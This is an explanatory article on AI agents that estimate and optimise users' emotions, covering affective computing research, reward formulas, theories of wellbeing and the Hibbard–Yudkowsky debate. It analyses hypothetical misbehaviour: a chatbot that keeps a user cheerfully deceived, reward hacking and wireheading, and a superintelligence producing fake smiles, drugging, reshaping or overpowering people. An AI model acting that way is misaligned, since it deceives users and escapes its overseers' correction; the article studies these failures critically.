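# Emotion-guided agents: AI that acts on an estimate of how its user feels

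## What an emotion-guided agent is

An emotion-guided agent is an AI system that estimates how its user feels and adjusts its behavior based on that estimate. The agent may be a chatbot, a tutoring program or a robot, and the estimate may come from typed words, a voice, a face or signals from the body. Such systems belong to affective computing, a branch of computer science about thirty years old that deals with machines and human emotion. Many also aim to keep the user in a good mood, during one conversation or over weeks.

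Suppose someone sends a colleague an angry email, blaming the colleague for a delay that the colleague didn't cause. An hour later the sender feels awful, pastes the email into a chatbot and asks whether they did anything wrong.

The chatbot reads the message and estimates, from its wording and the fact that the sender is asking at all, that the sender is upset, probably guilty and a little afraid of what comes next. It then chooses a reply. It could tell the sender that they did nothing wrong and that anyone under that much pressure would have snapped. Or it could tell them that the email was unfair, that an apology today would probably repair most of the damage, and that it can help write one. The sender's answer gives the chatbot new evidence about how they feel, and the loop of sensing, estimating, choosing and observing repeats. If the sender answers the reassuring reply with "thanks,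 I feel so much better", that looks like success, even though the loop includes no information about the colleague, who still has the email, or about next week, when the two of them have to work together.

### Words and numbers for feelings

*Affect* is the general term for feeling states. An *emotion* is a short feeling state about something in particular. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) gives a common definition of emotion as a response to a significant stimulus that arouses brain and body, comes with a subjective feeling and pushes toward some action. The sender's guilt fits this definition because it is about the email and pushes them to mend things or to hide. A *mood* lasts longer and need not be about anything in particular. The sender may have been irritable since Monday, which could explain the tone of the email. *Wellbeing*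 is how well a person's life is going for them, and it may include things other than feelings, such as having a colleague who still trusts them.

Psychologists often place affect on three scales. *Valence* is how pleasant the state is, *arousal* is how activated the person is, and *dominance* is how much in control they feel. On a scale from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral, the sender's valence might be 2, their arousal 7 because they are agitated, and their dominance 3 because they can't unsend the email. A rival approach sorts feelings into named categories such as anger, fear, joy and sadness. Moerland and colleagues report a long-standing complaint that the scales separate emotions like anger and disgust poorly.

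A scale appeals to people building agents because it lets them measure improvement. If reassurance moves the sender from 2 to 6, the agent has gained four points. But the colleague who opened the email would also score 2, and needs a very different reply.

### Context, trigger or objective

An agent can use the estimate as *context* to shape how it replies. The chatbot opens gently, keeps its sentences short, and leaves out the lecture on office manners, but it still tells the sender that the email was unfair. If the estimate is wrong, perhaps because the sender was exaggerating for effect, the reply sounds odd and the sender can correct the chatbot.

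It can also use the estimate as a *trigger*, starting a procedure when the estimate passes a threshold. A developer might have the agent show a crisis line's number, or hand the conversation to a human, when it detects signs of despair. How well this works depends mostly on the threshold. If it is too low, the agent offers a suicide hotline to someone who only regrets an email, and if it is too high, the agent misses a person in danger. Developers can count both kinds of error, at least in principle, and outsiders can inspect the rule.

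The estimate can also be the *objective*, meaning that the agent tries to raise it. An estimate used as context or as a trigger does harm mostly when it is wrong, but an objective can do harm even when the estimate is right. The sender really does feel better after hearing that they did nothing wrong, so an agent with a perfect emotion detector would have every reason to give the next person the same answer. Errors also become more dangerous, because an agent that searches for replies that raise the estimate will find some that the detector scores too high.

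In practice, the uses overlap. A developer who tries ten versions of a chatbot and keeps the one whose users sound happiest has made emotion an objective, even if that objective appears nowhere in the code.

The deliberate way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which, as Akalin and Loutfi (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, explain it, an agent discovers good behaviour by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state (here, the conversation so far plus the estimate), takes an action (a reply) and receives a *reward*, which is just a number. Its *policy* is the rule that picks the action: for each state, the probability of each possible reply. Training shifts the policy toward replies that brought high reward, and the agent must try an unfamiliar reply now and then, or it would never find a better one. Later rewards count too, at a discount.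 The quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps further off counts for about a third as much. If the reward is the rise in valence, moving the sender from 2 to 6 earns 4. A $\gamma$ close to 1 makes the agent patient within the conversation, but it cannot bring in next week's quarrel with the colleague, because no reward ever arrives from next week.

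A robot tutor from 2016 shows how the pieces fit. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, put a furry robot the size of a teddy bear into three preschool classrooms, where it played a Spanish vocabulary game with children aged three to five over two months. A phone beside the robot ran commercial software that scored each child's face for valence $v$, from −100 to 100, and engagement $e$, from 0 to 100. Earlier tutoring programs had mostly used such readings as triggers for fixed rules, such as a supportive comment for a discouraged pupil. In this robot the readings formed part of the state, along with whether the child was on task and had answered correctly, and so helped to select one of seven responses, which ranged from excitement to a yawn and included doing nothing. They also made up the whole of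 the reward:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{v+100}{2} + 0.6\,e$$

The reward is 50 when a child has a neutral face ($v = 0$) and middling engagement ($e = 50$). If the child smiles and $v$ rises to 50, the reward rises to 60. If the child learns the Spanish word for "monkey" without a change of expression, the reward does not increase.

Thirty-four children took part. Gordon and colleagues excluded those who had too few sessions or did not follow the robot's English, then compared nine children whose robot kept learning with nine whose robot kept its starting policy, which largely mirrored the child's own state. From the first session to the last, average valence rose by 7 points in the group with the learning robot and fell by 18 in the other. The difference between those changes was statistically significant, although the groups did not differ significantly in either session alone. The software that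 measured valence also supplied the learning robot's reward for it. Children did pick up some Spanish, mostly the words the game repeated most, but Gordon and colleagues did not compare vocabulary between the two groups, so their results do not show whether the happier children learned more.

In the same experiment, the children's valence went up and their engagement went down when the robot gave its long yawn, so the two halves of the reward could move in opposite directions. The software also never detected a lasting negative state in any child, so the robot had no chance to learn how to respond to someone unhappy, like the email sender.

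### Agents with emotions of their own

A related line of research gives the agent simulated emotions, and the shared vocabulary often causes confusion. Moerland and colleagues surveyed 52 such papers and distinguished them from work in which a machine learns from a human's emotions. *Q-Learning with Basic Emotions* (Badoy and Teknomo, 2016), for instance, describes a simulated predator hunting a motionless prey on a 15-by-15 grid. The program labelled the predator's situation as joy, sadness, fear or anger by comparing the number of steps it had taken with the number it expected. A "joyful" predator moved fast and at random, while a "frightened" one moved slowly toward the greatest reward. *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion* (Broekens) suggests that joy and distress correspond to an error signal in learning, roughly the gap between how well things went and how well the agent had predicted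 they would go. This work may help agents learn faster or make robots easier to understand. It has no bearing on how a chatbot should treat an upset person, because it models only the agent's simulated emotions.

### From the piano teacher to the chatbot

Rosalind Picard named affective computing in *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report from the MIT Media Lab, which defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Her central example is a computer piano teacher that reads the pupil's face as well as the playing. It gives harder exercises to a pupil who is doing well and still interested, and slows down and offers encouragement to one who is frustrated and making many errors. If a pupil is distressed but making no errors, the cause might be a stuck key or a moving requiem, so the program may need to ask. Throughout, the system "tries to maximize pleasure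 and interest, while minimizing distress". Emotion was therefore an objective from the start, but the piano teacher could also use the pupil's wrong notes as a check on how the lesson was going.

Picard noted that nobody can observe another person's emotional state directly, only its expression, so she used "recognizing emotions" as shorthand for measuring behaviour that very probably goes with an underlying emotion. One model she proposed has three hidden states (interest, distress and joy). Each has some probability of changing into another and of producing visible or audible signs, such as an inflection of the voice. Given a series of signs, an algorithm infers the most likely series of states. She also thought that a computer that reads emotions should show people its reading, which would let the email sender see the 2 and dispute it.

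A book with the same title followed in 1997. MIT News' *Picard lecture explores computers' affective potential* reported that, at a lecture to mark its publication, Picard welcomed sceptics and said she had been one herself a few years before. Her group soon had a working example. *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, by Klein, Moon and Picard, proposed building computers that actively help people recover from bad feelings. Picard describes the group's experiment in *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* (2000). Seventy people played an easy, boring web game for a chance at a prize, and for 36 of them fake network delays kept freezing it. Each player then had a typed exchange with one of three programs. The first asked only about the game. The second also asked about the player's feelings and gave room to vent. The third, the emotion-support program, offered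 sympathy, checked whether it had understood, and in extreme cases apologised on the computer's behalf. Everyone then had to return to the game for at least three minutes and could play for up to twenty. Players who had received sympathy played significantly longer than those in either other group, whether or not their game had frozen.

The researchers measured playing time because they distrusted self-report, and they took longer play as a sign of less frustration. That is a fair reading, but the program also got people to spend more time on a boring game without repairing anything. Picard herself found this disturbing because companies might ship barely debugged products and soothe customers afterwards. She guessed that sympathy without repair would stop working once customers noticed, though it might keep working if it came from a program in the role of a friend. In his MIT thesis, *Computer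 Response to User Frustration*, Klein claimed an emotional benefit only "in the short term". As a safeguard, Picard left the user in charge. Her lab's wearable music player would pick songs to cheer up its wearer only if the wearer had asked for that.

Roboticists, meanwhile, had begun to treat the human face as a source of reward. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes several of these experiments. In one, Joost Broekens had a person watch a simulated robot look for food in a grid world, with nine stickers on the watcher's face to help the software. Positive expressions added to the robot's reward and negative ones subtracted from it. The robot learned significantly faster than one without a watcher. A smile in that experiment means "good move", and whether the watcher is happy doesn't matter. Leite and colleagues built a chess companion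 for children that tried out different empathic responses and took as its reward the change in the child's valence from before the response to after it. There the better feeling is the goal itself, and moving the email sender from 2 to 6 is a reward of the same type. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) mentions an agent that falls between these two types. Its designers modelled when people smile during a task and then biased the agent toward behaviour likely to bring smiles. Bill Hibbard had gone much further in 2001, proposing superintelligent machines that learn from human happiness.

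Facial expressions proved to be an awkward signal for teaching an agent. Li and colleagues had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum train an agent to play a Mario-style video game. Visitors who were told that their expressions would count tended to exaggerate them, which made the expressions easier for software to interpret but presumably less natural. The agent in the museum learned only from key presses, and the team later tested learning from faces in simulation. Akalin and Loutfi add that human teachers give more reward than punishment, and less feedback of any kind as they tire.

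These methods required equipment that users had to be willing to put up with. When Picard's group asked nine regular users of a large software package at MIT how they would like to signal their feelings to it, none chose a video camera. Picard noted that people could simply type how they felt if computers became good enough at processing language. Large language models, which learn to predict and produce text from enormous amounts of it, are now good enough, and they also pick up feelings that users didn't set out to report. The email sender's question is about an email, but its phrasing also conveys guilt. The estimate doesn't have to exist as a separate number, because the same network processes the user's words and produces the reply. An upset message tends to get a gentler reply even without an instruction to that effect. Developers can make the estimate explicit by having a model rate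 the user's valence from 1 to 9, and can then train on that number. RLVER, a 2025 method, trains on feedback from a language model that plays the user and reports how each reply made that user feel.

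## Choosing the target: a better mood, lasting good feeling or wellbeing

A developer who makes emotion the objective still has to decide which readings count. The chatbot that answers the email sender could be rewarded for the sender's valence when the chat ends or over the following week, and the choice changes which reply scores highest. The developer might instead aim at wellbeing, but would then have to ask whether any set of valence readings amounts to wellbeing.

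### Three formulas and three replies

Let $v_0$ be the sender's valence at the end of the chat, on the scale from 1 to 9, and let $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_n$ be later readings. The simplest target is mood at the end of the chat:

$$T_{\text{end}} = v_0$$

An agent that is supposed to bring about *sustained positive affect*, meaning pleasant feeling that lasts for days or weeks, needs the later readings too. The developer can add them up:

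$$T_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=0}^{n} v_i$$

Or the developer can discount the later readings, as reinforcement learning discounts later rewards:

$$T_{\text{disc}} = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \gamma^i v_i$$

The discounted sum equals the plain sum when $\gamma = 1$ and leaves only the end-of-chat reading when $\gamma = 0$, so values in between give a target between the other two.

The chatbot could reply in three ways. Reply A reassures the sender that they did nothing wrong. Reply B comforts the sender, then tells them that the email was unfair and that they should apologise. Reply C misleads the sender by telling them that the email was perfectly reasonable. The chatbot then keeps misleading them over the following week. Whenever the colleague seems cold, it offers a cheerful explanation, such as a deadline, a sick child or not being a morning person. The readings below are invented.

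| Reply | End of chat | Next day | A week later | Plain sum | Discounted sum, $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reassures | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 9.75 |
| B: comforts, then names the fault | 4 | 6 | 7 | 17 | 8.75 |
| C: keeps the sender cheerfully misled | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 12.25 |

On mood at the end of the chat, A beats B by 7 to 4. Then the sender who heard A goes to work and meets the colleague, while the sender who heard B has apologised and is starting to feel better. On the plain sum B wins by 17 to 14. With a discount, B wins when

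$$4 + 6\gamma + 7\gamma^2 > 7 + 4\gamma + 3\gamma^2$$

which holds once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.65. That figure discounts once per reading, although the second gap is six times as long as the first. If the developer discounts once per day instead, the last reading gets a weight of $\gamma^7$ and the threshold rises to about 0.85. An agent with a daily factor of 0.8 may sound fairly patient, and it would still choose to tell the sender that they did nothing wrong.

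C ties with A at the end of the chat and has a higher sum than both of its rivals at any discount, as long as later readings count at all. A did worse over the longer horizon because its false comfort failed within a week. C's false comfort lasts, so its later readings are good, and they would stay good for a year if the chatbot could keep the story going. More readings would give the developer a better picture of how the sender feels, but they wouldn't reveal the problem with C, which is that the comfort is false.

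Small choices in how reward is calculated also matter. Some agents, such as the children's chess companion, earn reward for the change in valence instead of its level. Without a discount on later rewards, the changes add up to the last reading minus the starting one. From a start at 2, A then earns 1, while B and C both earn 5, so the agent has no reason to prefer honesty to deceit. Any discount puts C ahead again, because its gain comes sooner.

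A sum also grows with the number of readings. Each reading adds at least 1 on this scale, so a miserable sender who comes back on six days and scores 3 each time adds up to 18, more than B's 17. If the developer subtracted 5 from every reading so that a neutral mood counted as zero, an unhappy user would lower the total only while they kept coming back, and the agent would score better if they left.

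### Why some people would still object to reply C

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Hedonists* hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. On this view, if valence readings capture pleasantness accurately, the sum of valence over a whole life is wellbeing, and reply C is best for the sender.

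On *desire-based* theories, a life goes well when the person gets what they want, whether or not they ever find out. The sender wants to be on good terms with the colleague. Under reply C, they wrongly believe that they are, so the desire goes unmet. Desire theorists often count only the desires that a person would have if they knew the relevant facts, which counts further against C. But if the sender truly wants only to feel better, these theories give no reason to object to C.

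On *objective-list* theories, some things are good for people even if they neither want nor enjoy them. The philosopher William Frankena drew up a long list of goods that includes truth, friendship and freedom as well as pleasure. *Complexity of value*, an article on the forum LessWrong, uses his list to argue that human values can't be reduced to one another and that no short program could capture them. Reply C gives the sender one item on the list and takes away at least one other. Whether this leaves the sender worse off depends on how much each item weighs, and such lists rarely include weights.

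The best-known argument against hedonism is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes on their brain would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Most readers feel that nobody should plug in for life, even though life in the tank would feel at least as good as life outside. Nozick thought this was because people want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the experience of it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* draws on thought experiments from moral philosophy to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. Reply C is a milder version of the tank, because it gives the sender the experience of a good working relationship without the relationship.

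Hedonists reply that this reaction is weak evidence, partly because people dislike giving up the life they have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story, telling students that they were already in such a machine and could leave, a large share of them preferred to stay. People also learn early that false beliefs tend to end in pain, as reply A does, and they may keep valuing truth out of habit even in a story where false beliefs don't lead to pain. People can also refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to their own good. A parent who stays out of the tank to bring up their children does so out of love for them, which doesn't show that the tank would be bad for the parent.

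These replies weaken Nozick's argument, but they don't establish hedonism. The students who chose to stay may have been attached to the life they knew, which isn't a preference for pleasure either.

All three families can rank B above A on the invented readings, so for someone building a chatbot the disagreement is about C. Even a hedonist has reasons to reject most versions of C that a real chatbot could attempt. The sender has to go years without discovering the lie, despite contact with a colleague who knows the truth. A hedonist who cares about everyone's pleasure will also count the colleague's feelings, even though the sender's valence doesn't measure them. If the sender never discovers the lie and the colleague is no worse off, a hedonist approves of C and many other people don't, and an emotion detector can't settle which of them is right.

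Moral theories that take total pleasure as their target have long had problems. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) compares these with problems in reinforcement learning: harmful side effects, *reward hacking* (earning the reward through a loophole) and *wireheading* (seizing control of the reward signal). It suggests that AI researchers look at how moral philosophers have tried to fix their theories.

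### The case for reading emotions anyway

Developers have to train on some target, and the usual alternatives to emotion also have serious faults. The fullest case for emotion as the target comes from Hume AI, a company that sells software for measuring vocal and facial expression, and from the nonprofit attached to it. The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* begins with the fact that many algorithms already optimize for clicks and time spent in an app because both are easy to count. People often click on things they enjoy, but they also click out of outrage, envy, insecurity or compulsion, and the log doesn't record the difference. Software that could tell delight from disgust would have information that the log lacks.

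In *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?*, Alan Cowen, an emotion scientist and the company's co-founder, makes the same case with examples. He imagines a social media feed that treats a user's anger as a sign that something has gone wrong, whereas current feeds treat it as a sign of interest. He also mentions people who use an exasperated tone with a customer service bot in the hope that it will learn from its mistake, though it doesn't.

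Literal requests leave things out as well. "Yes" would be a complete and accurate answer to the email sender who asks whether they did anything wrong, but their guilt suggests that they could also use help with an apology. When someone says "it's fine" to a chatbot in a flat voice, their tone may convey something different from their words, and a transcript keeps only the words. Hume AI reports that its software's error rate in inferring the moods of video bloggers was 2.4 times lower when it used their expressions as well as their words.

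Cowen's best argument is that neural networks with enough data already learn on their own to recognise emotional behaviour, and that people have little insight into what the networks learn or control over how they respond. So a developer who refuses to measure emotion may still end up with a system that influences users' emotions, and will have a harder time noticing it.

That case supports measuring emotion more strongly than it supports maximising it. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* describes a voice interface that detects tone as well as words and learns from users' reactions, "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". Cowen says he hopes for technology that makes people happier in the long run. But users react within seconds, and an agent trained only on those reactions would favour the reassuring reply over the honest one, as it would if trained on mood at the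 end of the chat. To learn that the honest reply works out better, it would need readings from the next day and the next week, or a good way of predicting them. The Hume Initiative does reject the crudest version of the idea, in which an algorithm shows people funny videos and hides bad news.

The nonprofit also warns that software that reads emotions could tempt people when they are most vulnerable. The company's list of uses includes coaching sales representatives and forecasting markets from sentiment. In those uses, the software may serve someone other than the person whose feelings it reads. The nonprofit recruited an ethics committee of researchers and lawyers, including Cowen, to write guidelines.

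The company's position changed in January 2026. eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) reports that Cowen and several engineers were joining Google DeepMind as part of a licensing agreement. HIT Consultant's *Hume AI Taps Appen Veteran Andrew Ettinger as CEO* (2026) reports that his successor came from the data company Appen and that the firm was expanding its research infrastructure business. In Content Engine's *Hume AI Appoints New CEO*, Cowen praises that infrastructure, which covers emotional data, evaluation and reinforcement learning, as what leading AI labs need. TechIntelPro's *Hume AI Names Andrew Ettinger CEO, Expands Partnerships* (2026) still introduced the company as one that aligns AI with human wellbeing. But a supplier probably has less say over the target than the maker of a finished product, because the lab that buys emotion scores decides whether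 to reward the score at the end of the chat or a week later, or to use it only as a warning.

### A target that the user writes

A different answer to the problem is to make human flourishing the goal instead of good feeling, as *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, May 2026) proposes. The paper's contributors include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the research it draws on, flourishing covers physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. Valence would be evidence about some of these but little evidence about others, such as close relationships, since a cheerful person may have no friends.

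*Alignment* is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and goals. Laukkonen and colleagues call most of its work so far "negative", because it steers systems away from harm without giving them anything good to aim for. They picture a landscape where safety rules are mountains that keep a system out of dangerous valleys but leave it to wander a wide plain of behaviour that is merely not unsafe. They propose adding good valleys for the system to roll into. They hope that a system drawn towards flourishing would be less prone to *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. They base this hope on an analogy with positive psychology, which set out to study what makes lives go well and turned out to relieve some psychiatric symptoms too. The conjecture is reasonable, but the effects of therapy on people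 are not evidence of how a language model responds to training.

The part of the proposal most relevant to the email is who chooses the goal. Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to decide what a system should pursue on their behalf, and they warn against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise. They contrast "consented guidance", where a user authorises the system to align their actions with their own deeper goals, with "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets those goals. Suppose the sender had told the chatbot a month ago, "If I've behaved badly, tell me, even if I'm upset." Reply B would then follow the sender's own instruction. Without such an instruction, a chatbot that picks B because honesty is good for people is making a decision about the sender's life. Few people would mind in this case, but a company could use the same reasoning to defend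 far more intrusive nudges.

The choice gets harder when the sender, at a valence of 2, types "please just tell me it's fine". Laukkonen and colleagues' emphasis on deeper goals favours last month's instruction, but they also accept that some people want a system that simply does what they ask. A user could even make reply C the default by setting the chatbot to keep them cheerful no matter what. Laukkonen and colleagues don't think every preference should be satisfied whether or not it is appropriate, but they also think the decision belongs to the user. These two views are hard to reconcile when a user knowingly asks for a pleasant lie.

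Valence is also a more practical target than flourishing, because developers can already train on a valence reading and don't yet have a similar number for flourishing. The obvious substitute would be to ask people a week later whether they are glad the chatbot answered as it did, and the sender who received reply C would say yes.

### What a perfect detector would fix

Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for years about an agent far more intelligent than any person. Their dispute helps separate problems caused by the choice of target from those caused by misreading people, because we can assume that such an agent detects emotions perfectly, which real detectors do not.

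In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Isaac Asimov's idea of governing robots by laws, because laws are ambiguous and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes. He wanted machines that love people. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex ones as a reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and those predictions would count towards the reward, so the machines would aim for people's happiness well into the future as well as their current mood.

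Hibbard himself saw some of the problems. A machine that maximised average happiness might earn reward by causing the deaths of unhappy people. A chatbot that gains when unhappy users leave has the same problem on a much smaller scale. A machine that valued being with people might force its company on them, so he suggested rewarding it when people want to be with it. Today that would be roughly a reward for engagement, which the Hume Initiative wants to get away from.

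In 2003 Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, challenged supporters of AI regulation on a mailing list to name one rule specific enough to enforce. In an email on 29 May, Hibbard proposed requiring any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps $10^{15}$ operations per second, to have human happiness as its only initial reward, measured by a detector that experts in human behaviour had trained. Yudkowsky answered that a machine could satisfy this rule with "euphoride", an imaginary euphoria drug, or with quintillions of microscopic mannequins. He argued that the plan would appear to work until the machine had the power to replace people with mannequins and expected to win the fight.

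Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that no intelligent machine would behave like that. He understood intelligence to mean having a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of actions. Such a model would connect happiness with family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He gave himself as an example, saying that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice motivates him, but that it had never occurred to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

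The reply does answer one kind of failure, because a machine that foresees next week will choose B over A and avoid any drug that brings misery later. But foresight only helps the machine find actions that raise its reward in the long run. If euphoride has no bad after-effects, a machine that looks further ahead has no reason to avoid it. It also has no reason to avoid reply C, which takes more foresight than A because the chatbot has to think of the sick child before the sender notices the cold shoulder. Hibbard's feelings about his wife are poor evidence, since he presumably cares about her as well as about how she sounds.

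The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in which he asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected in an email of 5 June 2006 that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a detector more accurate than a human, and that smiley faces would certainly not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) went further and called the scenario contradictory because it requires a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

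In an email of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky replied that the machine is its code, so it doesn't inspect that code and reject it for doing something the programmers would hate. He argued that while the machine is too weak to make molecular smileys, nobody has a chance to correct it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, they far outnumber the programmers' frowns.

The main technical point in Yudkowsky's argument is that telling things apart is different from sorting them as someone wants. In an email of 12 June 2006, he agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, since the two are different images, but that doesn't settle whether it would class both as "happy". Suppose the training examples are three smiles, labelled positive, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. A rule that counts human smiles and excludes smileys fits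 all the examples, and so does a rule that counts both, because none of the examples is a smiley.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky counts the concepts a machine could learn from images labelled positive or negative. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images. Each way of dividing those images into positive and negative is a different concept, which makes $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ concepts, and any realistic set of examples fits an enormous number of them. Which one a machine learns depends on how it generalises, and more computing power doesn't by itself make it generalise as its programmers hoped. He illustrates this with an old story about an army program that was meant to find camouflaged tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He says he never found the original source and the story may not be true.

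The email example has the same structure. In ordinary life, most people who sound content a week after a quarrel have made up. A detector trained on such people could learn to detect either that they have made up or that they sound content, and the labels would be almost the same. The labels would differ once an agent became good at producing one without the other.

Hibbard had by then given up the hard-wiring. In a design from 2004, one learning process keeps updating its idea of human happiness and earns reward when people agree with it, while a second learns how to make people happy in that sense. In an email of 15 June 2006, Hibbard argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine with that reward would come to classify things as people generally do, and nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not a human being. This is a better answer than the charge of contradiction. In the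 2001 plan, simple machines learned what happiness looks like and engineers then froze the result, so the superintelligence could understand that smileys aren't people and still earn reward for making them. The 2004 design at least connects the machine's growing understanding to its reward. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that the machine would then mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

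*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats the charge of contradiction, arguing that reducing happiness to a number of smileys can hardly be a sign of intelligence. But it also observes that people tend to maximise a stand-in for what they value once it has become their main objective, and few would conclude that they are stupid. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) makes the general point that a system can work out what its makers intended without having any motive to do it. Similarly, people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but have no qualms about using contraceptives.

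Suppose that Hibbard's detector classifies every case as people would, including cases that nobody has yet imagined. The problem of smileys and mannequins would disappear. Much of Yudkowsky's argument about training examples would no longer apply either, because it gives reasons to doubt that anyone could build such a detector. Any remaining problems would depend on what the detector is meant to detect.

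| What the detector recognises perfectly | What no longer earns reward | What still does |
|---|---|---|
| Human expressions of happiness | Smileys and mannequins | Real faces wired into a smile; reply C |
| Pleasant feeling | Wired faces | A euphoria drug without a hangover; reply C |
| Long-term life satisfaction | The drug | People altered so that they are easy to satisfy; reply C, unless deceived people don't count as satisfied |

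The wired faces are Yudkowsky's example. *Magical Categories* argues that even a flawless concept of a smile would work only while pleasing people was the machine's best way to get smiles. Hibbard addressed the drug objection in an exchange with Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, who suggested that the machine would switch on everyone's pleasure centres and leave them on. In an email of 8 June 2006, Hibbard answered that he meant long-term life satisfaction, which people see in those who are active and loved and have meaningful work, but not in someone with a permanently stimulated brain. Powell said that he wouldn't stimulate people's brains this way because he cares about what they say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine would be guided only by what makes them happy. Hibbard replied that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions.

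The detector in that reply no longer reads emotion in the sense Hibbard started with, because it takes account of what people say they want, whether they have love and work, and whether an informed observer would call them satisfied. It applies a theory of wellbeing that includes a good deal of the desire theory and the objective list. If it also does not count the misled sender as satisfied, reply C loses because somebody decided that being deceived is bad for people, a decision that better measurement of the sender's feelings would not have produced.

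In an email of 7 June 2006, Hibbard proposed conditions to close the remaining gaps. The machine should count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people, and it should weigh unhappiness more heavily than happiness. It should also model how people's dealings with each other affect each person's happiness, which would bring the colleague into the calculation. Yudkowsky called this rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. That seems too harsh, since counting the colleague would change the agent's choice in many ordinary quarrels. But Soares explains why a list of conditions never feels finished. If the machine would build mannequins, its makers can insist on real humans, and if it would then drug the humans, they can ban drugs. The machine will still seek the highest score, so it will move on to the nearest method that nobody has banned.

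Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admits a problem that none of his conditions prevented. A machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would alter the people so that it could satisfy them more easily. He still maintained that the smiley argument had always been mistaken, and called it moot. Soares writes in a footnote that Hibbard had acknowledged the flaw of easily made imitations. That isn't quite right, because Hibbard conceded a different flaw, which is in some ways worse. It can occur even if the machine recognizes satisfaction correctly, because the altered people really are satisfied. A detector that keeps learning from human agreement would be learning from people whom the machine had already changed.

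A chatbot can't rebuild people, but it can change them a little by talking to them. The sender feels awful because they care what the colleague thinks. Over a few months of friendly conversation, a chatbot could encourage them to care less about what this colleague, or any colleague, thinks, until an unfair email no longer bothers them. Their valence would rise and stay higher, and the readings would be correct.

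## Estimating how the person feels

Real emotion detectors make many mistakes, and it's often unclear what counts as one. Suppose the email sender types "well, I've really done it now". A friend reading over their shoulder sees panic and would rate the sender's valence at 2. When the chatbot asks the sender for a number, they say 4. They may be playing it down, or they may joke when they're nervous and not have noticed how bad they feel. If the true figure is 3, a detector that outputs 2 matches the friend's rating but is two points below the sender's answer and one point below the true figure.

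### What counts as a right answer

Developers need examples labelled with the right answer to train and test a detector. Nobody can record the feeling itself, a difficulty known as the ground-truth problem, so developers use an onlooker's judgement or a *self-report*, the person's own rating. A detector trained on onlookers' judgements learns to predict those judgements, and its test scores don't measure how far they were from what the person felt.

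*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of research on faces and emotion, points out that what experimenters call accuracy is agreement between judgements. Measuring the body has the same problem, because before scientists can look for the physical changes that accompany fear, somebody has to decide when the participant was afraid. They usually do this by asking the participant or by assuming that something, such as a snake, is frightening.

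Self-report is the closest available substitute for the feeling, but people can be in an emotional state without noticing it, and some have great difficulty putting feelings into words. Others may differ in how they turn a feeling into a word or a number. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) showed the same 2,185 short videos to English-language and Japanese participants. The two groups agreed closely about which videos were amusing or sad. Their valence ratings had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. For arousal the correlation was about −0.07, so one group's ratings didn't help predict the other's. An agent that estimates arousal is therefore estimating something people may not report consistently.

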